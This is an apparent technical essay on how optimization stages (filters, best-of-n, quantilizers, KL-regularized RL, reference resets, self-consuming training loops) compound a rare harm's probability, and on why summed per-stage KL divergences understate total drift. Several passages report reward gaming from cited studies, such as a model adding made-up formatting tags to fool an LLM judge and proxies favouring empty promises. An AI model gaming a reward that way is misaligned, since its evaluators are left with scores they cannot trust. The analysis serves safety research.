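The stages can use different methods and unrelated scores, in any order, as long as every cap is finite. At the help desk, a top-tenth filter followed by best-of-16 has a combined cap of 160. If the staff disclose account details in one answer out of 100,000, the system will do so in at most one out of 625. Adding a best-of-54 stage between the two raises the cap to 8,640 and the limit to 8.6% of answers. The guarantee no longer limits a particular harm once the combined cap reaches one divided by the harm's base probability. For a one-in-a-billion outcome and stages that each have a cap of 10, this happens after nine stages.

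This limit is a worst case, because a harmful outcome becomes more likely by the full factor only if it ranks near the top in every stage. Disclosures that annoy customers would probably become rarer as the system's ratings improved, but disclosures that please the customer who asked could become almost as common as the limit allows.

Filters, quantilizers and best-of-n always have a finite cap on how much more likely they can make any outcome. KL-regularized reinforcement learning has one at its optimum if the reward is bounded. If the best and worst possible rewards differ by R, no outcome becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely. At the help desk, with ratings from 0 to 3 and β = 1, this bound is about 20, while the actual cap was 5.9. A reward with no maximum may give no cap, and a training run that stops before the optimum may exceed the exp(R/β) bound.

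Cloning is harder to cap, because the cap becomes infinite if the clone gives any probability to behaviour outside the demonstrations. Carey proves that a strategy with even one such action has no lower limit on its performance, because the demonstrations give no information about how bad that action is. A designer who can show that cloning adds at most a small probability ε of harm can treat ε as an added risk that later stages multiply. ε has to be very small, because best-of-54 followed by best-of-16 could turn an added 0.1% into 58%.

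Caps also multiply when a system separately quantilizes each of several decisions that lead to one outcome. Suppose the help desk's system writes three replies and draws each from the top tenth of what the staff would write at that point. If the replies go to unrelated customers and the harms add up, the expected total harm rises at most tenfold. But if they form one conversation, its cap is 1,000, so harm that needs a particular combination, such as asking for an account number, then a password, and then moving the money, could become 1,000 times as likely. This helps explain Taylor's finding, which MIRI reports, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

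### What a KL limit rules out

If an outcome has probability 10^-9 among the staff, 0.01 after the first stage and 0.5 after the second, and all other outcomes keep their relative proportions, the first stage has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and the second 1.61. The developers would record a sum of about 1.8 nats, but the KL divergence of the final distribution from the staff's is 9.67 nats. The combined ratio cap is 5 × 10^8.

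Suppose an outcome has a log density ratio of 16.1 nats in the first stage but only a 1% share of that stage's output. It then adds little to the stage's average log ratio, which is 0.15 nats. If the second stage raises the outcome's share to half, the average of the same first-stage log ratios rises to 8.1 nats.

A general bound connects a KL divergence to the probability of a harmful event. Let A be any set of outcomes, with probability δ under p0 and P under the final system. Sorting outcomes into just two groups, A and everything else, can only lower the divergence, so

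KL ≥ P log(P/δ) + (1−P) log((1−P)/(1−δ))

The part of the last term that contains δ is never negative and can be dropped. What remains is P log(1/δ) plus P log P + (1−P) log(1−P), and the smallest value the last two terms can reach together is −log 2, when P is one half. Rearranging gives

P(A) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/δ)

In the example, log(1/δ) is 20.7, so the bound is (9.67 + 0.69)/20.7, or 50%, which equals the outcome's true probability. Developers who used the sum of the two stage divergences instead of the total divergence would calculate a bound of 12%.

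Under a limit on total KL divergence, the bound on an outcome's probability depends only weakly on how rare the outcome is among humans. With a limit of 3 nats, an outcome with a base probability of 10^-6 could reach 27%. Making it a thousand times rarer lowers the bound only to 18%. If the 3 nats instead limit the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's final and base probabilities, no outcome can become more than about 20 times as likely. The bounds are then 0.002% and 0.000002%, so they fall in proportion to the base probability.

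Dividing a change into more stages makes the recorded sum of KL divergences even less informative. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change. If ten equal steps produce the same change as one, each has about a hundredth of the divergence, and the sum falls to about a tenth. Fifty suitably spaced stages can raise an outcome's probability from one in a billion to 1 with no stage's divergence above 0.013 nats. Those divergences sum to about 0.11 nats, while the final distribution's divergence from the original is 20.7 nats. A limit on the sum of the stages' divergences therefore guarantees nothing unless the designer also limits the number of stages.

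A weaker guarantee does survive. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality, by which a KL divergence of κ can change the probability of harm by at most √(κ/2). These changes are differences in probability, so the limits add across stages. Ten stages of 0.001 nats each can raise the probability of any harm by at most 22 percentage points. This is useful when the stages are few and very small, but the limit doesn't depend on the base probability. For the two stages in the example, the limits are 27 and 90 points, which total more than 100 and so rule out nothing. According to the paper, such a limit also applies only in the context where the divergence was measured, so the penalty in its own training runs gives no bound for plain chat.

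The planned help-desk pipeline shows the practical difference. Suppose the staff disclose account details once in a billion answers and the clone copies the filtered data exactly. The top-tenth filter raises the probability of disclosure to at most 10^-8. If the only limit on the reinforcement-learning stage is a KL divergence of 3 nats, that stage could raise the probability to 20%. At least one of 16 draws would then contain a disclosure 97% of the time, and best-of-16 might pick a disclosure whenever there is one. If the developers instead used best-of-54 for the middle stage, which also has a divergence of 3 nats, the probability of disclosure after the final selection would be less than one in 100,000.

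### Rényi divergences between KL and the cap

Under the triangle inequality, which ordinary distances satisfy, a direct route is never longer than a route through an intermediate point. KL divergence does not satisfy it, since the stages' divergences in the example sum to 1.8 nats but the total divergence is 9.67 nats. The logarithm of the ratio cap does satisfy it, because the combined cap is at most the product of the stages' caps, so its logarithm is at most the sum of theirs.

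Both belong to the Rényi family, KL at order 1 and the log cap at infinite order. For an order α between them, the divergence is

D_α(p1‖p0) = log(average of (p1/p0)^(α−1) under p1) / (α−1)

Larger values of α give more influence to the outcomes with the largest ratios. At order 2, the formula is the logarithm of the average density ratio, whereas KL is the average of the logarithm. The example's first stage raises one outcome's probability ten-million-fold, to 1%, so the average ratio is about 100,000. This gives 11.5 nats at order 2, compared with 0.15 for KL. A designer who measured the first stage at order 2 would see that something had changed a great deal.

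Intermediate orders still don't satisfy the triangle inequality. At order 2, the example's stages have divergences of 11.5 and 3.2 nats, which sum to 14.7, but the total divergence is 19.3. Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product, gives a weaker version in which the total at order 2 is at most the first stage's divergence at order 3 plus one and a half times the second stage's at order 4. Designers can therefore combine intermediate budgets if they measure each stage at a higher order than they need for the total.

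There is also a bound on rare events. The outcomes in A contribute at least P × (P/δ)^(α−1) to the average in the definition, which leads to

P(A) ≤ (δ × exp(D_α))^((α−1)/α)

The table shows the bounds applied repeatedly to an outcome with base probability 10^-9, where each stage is limited to 3 nats measured from the previous stage.

| Each stage's limit of 3 nats applies to | After one stage | After two | After three |
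|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 18% | no limit | no limit |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.014% | 5.3% | no limit |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 8.7 × 10^-6 | 0.04% |
| Logarithm of the ratio cap | 2.0 × 10^-8 | 4.0 × 10^-7 | 8.1 × 10^-6 |

The restrictions in the rows differ in severity because a stage's Rényi divergence rises with the order, except for a filter, where it is log(1/q) at every order. For KL-regularized reinforcement learning with normally distributed scores, the divergence of order α is α times the KL divergence. A training stage with a KL divergence of 3 nats therefore has a divergence of 6 nats at order 2 and 30 nats at order 10, and the divergence grows without limit as the order increases.

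Intermediate orders are most useful for stages like this one. After 3 nats of such training, the best order, about 2.6, gives a bound of 0.035% for a one-in-a-billion outcome, while KL alone gives 18%. The outcome's true probability would be about 0.02% even if it were the highest-scoring billionth of all answers. If the reward model's scores are normally distributed over the clone's answers, the worst case for the whole help-desk pipeline falls from 97% to about 1.2%, because most of the 97% came from not knowing how the scores behave at the extreme.

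KL budgets add when the divergence of every part of the process is measured from the same reference. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses this to limit how much copyrighted text a language model reproduces. It combines a "risky" model that may have memorized such text with a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the method uses the distribution closest to the risky model's that is still within a set KL divergence of the safe model's. The divergence for a complete text is the sum of its tokens' divergences, averaged over the texts the system writes, so the limits on the tokens add up to a limit on the text. In successive stages of optimization, the reference changes each time, so this addition rule no longer applies.

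He and colleagues also prove a version of their guarantee for the infinite-order divergence. Suppose the safe model would write a certain passage with probability e^-500, and the limit for the whole text is 50 nats. A KL limit would still allow the system to write the passage about 10% of the time, while a limit on the log ratio would keep the probability to at most e^-450.

### Proxy errors with heavy tails

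The worst cases for KL occur only when the score rewards a very rare outcome enough to make the system produce it more often. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when a proxy reward does this. It treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error and examines how quickly the probability of very large errors falls under the base model. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

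Suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then have probability 10^-9. Raising that probability to 1% takes 0.15 nats of KL divergence, the same as the first stage of the earlier example, and adds about 15 points to the average proxy reward. Errors above a million have probability 10^-18. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 points and takes only 0.0003 nats. By going further into the tail, an optimizer can achieve any gain in average proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence. If the error had an exponential tail instead, with probability e^-t of exceeding t, a gain of 15 points would require at least 12 nats by any method.

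Kwa and colleagues prove that for every heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite average, there are policies with an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence from the base model near zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, some of these policies have a true reward no better than the base model's. But if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no maximum, the optimal policy's true reward rises without limit as the KL penalty weight β falls towards zero.

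Doing no better than the base model might not be catastrophic after a single stage. The system behaves as before except in a tiny fraction of cases, so an evaluation after that stage could easily find nothing wrong. But the next stage can make those rare cases much more common. In the earlier example, the first stage used 0.15 nats to raise an outcome to 1% of answers, and the second could then raise it to half of all answers with another 1.61 nats.

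A ratio cap prevents a sudden rise in a rare outcome but doesn't make a heavy-tailed score useful. Kwa and colleagues also study filters and quantilizers that keep only outputs whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If the error in the proxy is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back down to the base level, because the outputs that pass are mostly those with large errors. Expected harm is still at most 1/q times the base level, where q is the fraction of outputs that pass, but this limit rises with the threshold even as the gain in true reward shrinks.

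The evidence on whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors is limited but fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random text. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one had a reward of 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary output. Llama was so unlikely to write it that a model using it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, while the average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

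These tests measured the tail of the reward, not of the error, and the search covered a small part of the possible inputs. The theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training both the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow. A bounded reward rules out the problem. Light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome, because the favourable theorem also assumes that errors are independent of the true reward. The researchers consider this assumption unrealistic and suggest that dependence between the two explains why overoptimization occurs even with light-tailed reward models. Their base policy is a language model, so "no better than the base" doesn't mean as good as a vetted human.

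### Drift and the safety of the starting point

A quantilizer can also choose successor systems instead of answers. The current system proposes a range of successors and a score for ranking them, a quantilizer picks one from the top fraction, and the chosen system does the same in the next round. However, small errors might accumulate over the rounds until the system no longer resembles anything its designers approved.

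If every round only reweights the same fixed set of candidates, the product of the per-round caps limits how much more likely any candidate can become. Suppose one candidate in a million is catastrophic and each round keeps the top half, which at most doubles the catastrophic share. After ten rounds the probability of a catastrophic choice is at most 0.1%, and after twenty the bound no longer rules anything out. The probability reaches these limits only if the catastrophic candidates rank in the top half every round.

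Usually, however, each new system would propose candidates that the original distribution didn't contain. The product of the caps doesn't apply to these candidates, because their density ratios relative to p0 are infinite. But if at most a fraction ε of the candidates in any round is catastrophic, the chance of picking one is at most ε/q per round, or kε/q over k rounds. With ε at one in a million and q = 0.1, a hundred rounds have a combined risk of at most 0.1%. Under this condition the bound adds across rounds instead of multiplying, so drift looks much less alarming.

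The guarantee depends on ε staying small, which is hard to ensure because every system after the first supplies its own candidates. One possible safeguard is to accept a successor only if it halves the risk for the next round, which keeps the combined risk from exceeding 2ε/q over any number of rounds. But the current system has to estimate that risk, and a single bad estimate could lead it to accept a successor whose own estimates are worthless. The concern about drift is therefore justified, though the multiplied cap captures it only when the set of candidates stays fixed.

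The guarantee limits the probability of a harm to its base probability multiplied by the combined cap. With the combined cap of 8,640, a harm with a base probability of one in a billion stays below one in 100,000, but the guarantee sets no limit on a harm with a base probability of one in a thousand. Removing stages would help only so much in the second case, since even a cap of 10 allows the harm up to 1% of the time. One objection to the whole approach is that the arithmetic of filtering matters much less than whether the base distribution is safe. This is right if serious harm is fairly common in the base, but if it is very rare, the number and strength of the stages determine whether it stays rare.

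The objection is fairly strong for language models, because nobody has vetted the base they usually start from. It also suggests working on the base, since making a harm ten times rarer there compensates for a whole additional stage with a cap of 10. If harmful demonstrations make up 0.1% of the data, discarding them makes the remaining ones only 1.001 times as likely, and later reweighting can't bring back an outcome whose probability is zero. However, the filter can remove only the harm that someone recognizes, and cloning may bring back a little of what it removes.

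## What is left out when each stage measures from the last model?

At the help desk, the model cloned from the filtered demonstrations is both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference policy. The training log records each new version's KL divergence from this clone, so the recorded value starts at zero whatever the developers did to the data beforehand, and it excludes the 2.3 nats from the filter.

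Suppose two teams start from the same staff demonstrations. One clones all of them, the other clones only the top tenth, and each then applies 3 nats of reinforcement learning. Both logs end at 3 nats, but if the clones are exact, the second system is 5.3 nats from the staff, because a filter's divergence adds exactly to that of whatever follows it. A team that wanted a low recorded figure could do all its optimization by filtering. Keeping only the best one in 200 demonstrations moves the system 5.3 nats without any reinforcement learning, and a log that starts after the filter would record none of this.

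The imitation loss doesn't reveal the omission, because it depends only on the demonstrations that remain. Someone may have discarded the others months earlier without recording how many there were. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes a public example. The image generator Midjourney offers its users four pictures per request, and the dataset JourneyDB collects only the pictures that users chose to enlarge. If a developer trains on JourneyDB and measures KL divergence from the resulting model, the measurement leaves out the selection those users made.

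### Filtering, imitating and filtering again

Measuring from the last model misses more of the total optimization as developers repeat the cycle of sampling from the new model, keeping the preferred outputs and training on them. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop in which a person sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is how much the person likes the output. The next model imitates the picks. As with soft best-of-n, one round can make an output at most K times as likely. As K grows, the round approaches KL-regularized reinforcement learning with β = 1, so t rounds approach a single run with β = 1/t. The loop uses only supervised learning on what people chose, without a reward model or a KL penalty.

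Suppose help-desk customers choose between two replies in this way, where r is their rating of a reply. A customer who compares an empty promise with a fix picks the promise 73% of the time. The table shows how the loop proceeds from the staff's original answers, assuming that each model copies its training data exactly.

| Rounds | Empty promises | KL of the latest round | Sum of all rounds' KL | KL from the staff |
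|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 23.3% | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 47.6% | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 93.7% | 0.01 | 0.46 | 2.69 |

No round moves the system more than about 0.07 nats from its predecessor, yet after ten rounds nearly every answer is an empty promise.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that such a loop converges to the maximum reward. They assume that the model can represent any distribution and that the initial model can produce outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to the maximum. The average of exp(r), where r is the reward, then rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). This average converges to its maximum, and the variance goes to zero. If the initial model also gives some probability to outputs with exactly the maximum reward, the loop converges to the initial distribution restricted to those outputs.

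The limit is therefore a filter that keeps only the best-scoring outputs, and its total departure is the logarithm of one divided by their original share. At the help desk, where the best-scoring outputs were empty promises and made up 5% of the answers, the total is 3.0 nats. It would be 20.7 nats if the best-scoring output were one in a billion.

The experiments show the same concentration. The researchers started with a model trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and retrained the model on 2,500 of them, selected using a reward. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the model produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's highest probability for any class, the class shares also became increasingly unequal, although the reward didn't favour any class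 by name.

Older work in reinforcement learning reaches a similar conclusion for tasks with many steps. In reward-weighted regression, a system acts under its current policy, then retrains to imitate its own actions, each weighted by the total reward that followed. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows that each round multiplies an action's probability by its expected return (the future reward it leads to) and divides by the average return in that situation. In a one-step task, n rounds therefore weight each action by the nth power of its reward.

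Štrupl and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an optimal one under fairly strict conditions. Rewards must be positive and bounded, the sets of situations and actions must be compact (closed and bounded), and rewards and transitions must vary continuously. The initial policy must give every action positive probability, and the system must have access to the true returns and fit each new policy exactly. The gap between the policy's value and the optimal value shrinks at least geometrically when there are finitely many situations and actions, but it can shrink more slowly when they are continuous. Once a neural network approximates the policy, they expect at best a local optimum.

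In both theorems, the highest-scoring behaviour can be extremely rare at the start and still dominate in the end. This makes the cloning errors described earlier more serious. If a clone gives even a tiny probability to something the staff never do, and that behaviour scores highest, the loop converges to it.

If a strict pass-or-fail check filters a model's outputs and a new model clones the filtered outputs exactly, everything the new model produces passes. Repeating the check then changes nothing, and the total stays at log(1/q), where q is the original pass rate. Real clones still fail sometimes, so further rounds do have an effect in practice.

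### Adding original data in every round

Ferbach and colleagues also study loops that mix fresh samples from the original distribution into each round's training data. If people pick one of every K outputs and the picks make up less than 1/K of the training data, the KL divergence from the original distribution stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow. The limit is 0.69 nats when people choose between two outputs and the picks make up one-third of the data. It is 1.39 nats when they choose among four and the picks make up one-fifth.

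Picking from pairs shows why. Suppose no output is more than twice as likely as it was originally. Picking one output from each pair can at most double that, to four times. If one third of the training data are picks and two thirds are original samples, the next model gives the output at most 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 times its original probability. The argument doesn't depend on the reward, so it limits the ratio cap as well as the KL divergence. The quantilizer guarantee then holds with a factor of 2 for any number of rounds, as long as each model fits its training data exactly.

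The condition is hard to meet, since a loop that picks one output from every 20 would need more than 95% original data. The theorem doesn't cover the researchers' mixed experiment, because picks made up a third of the data and apparently came from groups of about 20. Even so, the class shares stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

Original data also can't correct the choices of which outputs to keep. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to protect a model trained on its own selected outputs from people who manipulated the selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a similar training loop in which users' preferences shift along with the model's outputs, so even the behaviour the loop converges to can drift.

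### How far does a real filter move a model?

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares filtering with reinforcement learning on the same problems. The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained language model rather than a model of vetted human behaviour. Each problem gives a range of integers and a series of operations to apply to it, and a program checks the final number.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the model wrote 192 answers to each problem and then trained on the correct ones. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, the current model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems at each of 300 steps. Training then raised or lowered each answer's probability according to how its reward compared with the average for the eight answers to that problem. Chaudhry ran each method three times on each of three problem sets: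 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed problems that the base model sometimes solved. Chaudhry used 27 runs to search for good RFT settings, but used one published recipe with small changes for GRPO.

On 300 new problems, the base model scored 67.3% when it always chose its most likely next token. The RFT models scored between 65.9% and 69.6%, and the GRPO models between 74.3% and 78.8%. GRPO's lead over RFT was 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the 73 selected problems. Chaudhry also ran three rounds of RFT on the selected problems, each sampling from the latest model, which narrowed the 10.9-point gap by 3.2 points. That gain is suggestive at best, because rerunning the same model on another machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points, and the three-round version also trained on more samples.

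The fraction of attempts the filter kept gives an estimate of its omitted divergence. On the mixed set's 34 hard problems, 595 of 6,528 attempts produced usable answers, or about 9%, so the filter adds roughly 2.4 nats on these problems. On the other 66 problems it kept about 58%, which adds roughly 0.5 nats. The filter departs furthest from the base model on the problems where that model is weakest, which a single average for the dataset would hide.

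However, the RFT models scored 23.3% to 29.7% on new hard problems, against 29.0% for the base model. The filter changed the training data a great deal, but little of that change carried over to new problems. In this experiment, counting the filter's full log(1/q) would probably overstate the departure on those problems. The gap between GRPO and RFT is also weak evidence about filtering in general, since this version of RFT barely improved on its starting point. Other studies that Chaudhry discusses resampled from the current model at every iteration and found that filtered training came close to GRPO.

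GRPO raised the share of correct answers among ordinary samples from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. But when the models had 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98.0% of them and the GRPO models solved slightly fewer. GRPO had mostly made successful behaviour more frequent, which is what we would expect from a stage that reweights existing outcomes. Its KL coefficient was zero, so no penalty limited how far training moved the model.

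### Reference resets

The KL count can also return to zero partway through training, when developers replace the reference policy with a recent version of the model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, uses such resets in prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). According to the report, the KL term may come to dominate the loss as training goes on, so that the policy changes less and less.

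Progress stalls at the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning because shifting probability to gain more reward would add an equal penalty. If the developers then make the current model the reference, the divergence drops to zero. Since zero is the minimum, the first small steps away from the new reference add almost no penalty, and the reward can move the model again.

When rounds share a reward, their values of 1/β add, so i rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/i. A developer who completes ten rounds at β = 0.1 is therefore training toward the same optimum as one who trains once at β = 0.01, even though β stays at 0.1 in the configuration file.

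NVIDIA started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the outputs of a larger reasoning model, so NVIDIA's divergence log began after all of the larger model's filtering and reinforcement learning. NVIDIA trained the small model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following in eight successive runs. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers sometimes reset both the reference model and the optimizer's internal state. Training became unstable and scores fell at the end of the first run, but scores improved again with the same setup after a reset.

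The final model beat its starting point by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The researchers also changed the data, the rewards and the number of sampled answers between runs, so the resets were only part of the method. In the third run, the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop, so the researchers added a penalty. They noticed the problem because response lengths jumped, but a rarer side effect might not have changed any of the figures they monitored.

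Their KL coefficient was only 0.0001. If the reward varies by one point, the earlier limit exp(R/β) lets an outcome become exp(10,000) times as likely, even before any reset. The penalty may well have stabilized training, as the report says, but it provided no useful safety guarantee.

### Do resets do more than weaken the penalty?

Using a smaller β with the original reference would at least leave the divergence count intact. Johannes Ackermann and colleagues compared that option with resets in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presented at ICML in 2026. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, with a large reward model standing in for the true reward and a separately trained one as the proxy. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no penalty strength they tried with the original reference matched the true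 reward that resets achieved.

The table shows how often the true-reward model preferred each system's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

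Resets helped in three of the four cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. They also did little for direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to where each round ends. A proxy reward can have sharp peaks, where a small change in the output produces a large and undeserved rise in score. After a reset, the reward climbs quickly and the training gradient grows. If training continues well past the point where the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the model settles in a flatter region. In their measurements, the proxy agreed better with the true reward on outputs from that region, so the next round starts where the proxy is more reliable.

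The measurements fit this account, though the supporting proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while language models choose from a fixed list of tokens. The proof also doesn't rule out regions that are flat and wrong. The results were less favourable on a second task, in which GPT-4.1 nano judged responses to general instructions. Resets scored higher than an ordinary KL penalty for the smallest of three models (17.4% against 16.9%) but lower for the other two (27.1% against 27.6%, and 49.2% against 52.8%). Penalizing the size of the gradient directly, with no KL term, did best for all three.

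### Moving anchors and fixed ones

BOND, a best-of-n training method from Sessa and colleagues, works in much the same way. It trains a model to imitate the best of a few samples from an anchor, which is an earlier version of the model, and then moves the anchor forward. In a summarization experiment, they updated the anchor every 1,000 steps and selected the best of two or four samples. These runs continued to gain reward, while runs with a fixed anchor soon stopped improving, even with the best of 16.

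Sessa and colleagues also plotted the divergence from the original model, which few such studies make so easy to see. The moving anchor made larger divergences practical, but at a given divergence it reached about the same reward as the fixed one. In a later version, the anchor is a running average of the model's weights. On Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, training with this average gave the same reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, but the model ended noticeably closer to the original. The divergence grew steadily throughout training, roughly as the rule for repeated best-of-2 predicts. The researchers see an advantage in not having to choose a level of regularization in advance, but it also means deciding when to stop training.

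Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) instead keep a fixed reference in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, penalizing each update for divergence from both the previous policy and the original fine-tuned model. The resets in the title restart text generation from partial texts in a dataset and don't change the reference. In their main theorem, the limit on the policy's divergence from the original grows linearly with the number of updates. After T updates it is T × r_max/λ nats, where r_max is the largest possible reward and λ is the strength of the penalty towards the original.

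The update rule implies a tighter limit than the theorem does. Part of each update moves the policy back towards the original, as in the version of repeated best-of-n that mixes the original reference back in, so the accumulated log ratio can never exceed r_max/λ. With a maximum reward of 3 and λ = 1, the log ratio stays below 3 nats after any number of updates, while the theorem would allow 30 after ten. If the developers dropped the penalty towards the original and kept only the one towards the previous policy, nothing would shrink the log ratio, and it could grow linearly.

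A policy can still end up far from a fixed reference. In the summarization experiment, the reference was a language model fine-tuned on summaries written by people, which is closer to a human base distribution than most references are. The trained policy still ended 16.8 nats from it, and a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended 16.3 nats away. The advantage of the fixed reference is that these figures include every update since fine-tuning.

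### Training without a KL penalty

Some recent recipes remove the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo removed it for tasks where a program can check the answer, while the developers of Kimi kept it for stability. The usual argument for removing it is that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* accepts this argument for models straight from pretraining but found a small penalty useful when starting from a model that could already reason.

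Without the penalty, most methods still use clipping to limit how far one update can go, but this doesn't limit the total change over many updates. NVIDIA's version, for example, gives no further credit once an answer has become 1.4 times as likely as it was under the policy that generated it. The next batch of answers comes from the updated policy, so the reference for this limit in effect resets with every batch. A factor of 1.4 per batch compounds to about 4 × 10^14 over 100 batches.

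Whether the penalty is worth keeping seems to depend on how easily the model can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, where the untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems. With a rule-based check of the answers, accuracy rose to 72.9% without a penalty and 72.4% with one. With another language model as the judge, accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In similar runs, a smaller model added brackets and made-up formatting tags that fooled the judge.

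### Does distance from the start matter?

A KL penalty towards a model with tolerable behaviour limits optimization in roughly the way a quantilizer does. On one view, developers give up that protection when they measure each stage's divergence from the previous stage's model instead. Many small departures can then add up to almost any behaviour, while each version's outputs still look sensible compared with those of the version before.

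Ackermann and colleagues instead want the policy to stay where the proxy reward is accurate. Keeping it near the starting model is one way to do that, because the reward model learned from outputs like that model's, but this also restricts what the policy can learn. If training can find other regions where the proxy is accurate, they see little reason to keep the policy near the start. Their results support this for ordinary quality, since policies trained with reset references usually wrote better summaries, as scored by the stand-in for the true reward.

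The quantilizer guarantee protects against rare harms that no score measures. It is less useful when it starts from an unvetted language model, so developers who reset from one may be giving up less than the first view suggests. They would give up more with a vetted human base, and they could not learn how much from higher win rates. Chang and colleagues, for example, judged 600 summaries per system. A sample of that size has about a 94% chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

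## Does repeated training against a proxy reward use up the same allowance?

A reward model is reliable mainly for outputs like those it was trained on, so the policy can move only a limited distance, its allowance, before the true reward starts to fall. Resetting the reference policy leaves the reward model unchanged, but training a new reward model on the latest policy's outputs might restore the allowance. If so, developers need to count only the distance the policy has moved since they last trained a reward model; otherwise, they have to count all the distance it has moved.

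### One reward model, one round of training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this allowance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* still presents as the seminal work on the subject. Collecting enough human comparisons was too expensive, so they used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward, in place of human judgments. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. The starting policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, which puts them closer to a human base distribution than most reference policies, though they were still models.

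The experiment includes a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, the proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which had nearly four times the sponge's proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a description of a pothole. The gold model scored that at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model also makes mistakes.

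Single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold reward, R, with one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further distance stops raising it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start because its slope there is infinite.

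In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, the policy loses the whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and in reinforcement learning a small drop in β raises the allowance a lot. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 nats. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at nearly the same KL divergence, so the size of the policy made almost no difference to the allowance.

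### Several rounds against one reward model

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.5, and that one stage of reinforcement learning moves the policy by d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats). The gold reward then rises by 2 × (1 − 0.5 log 2) ≈ 1.31.

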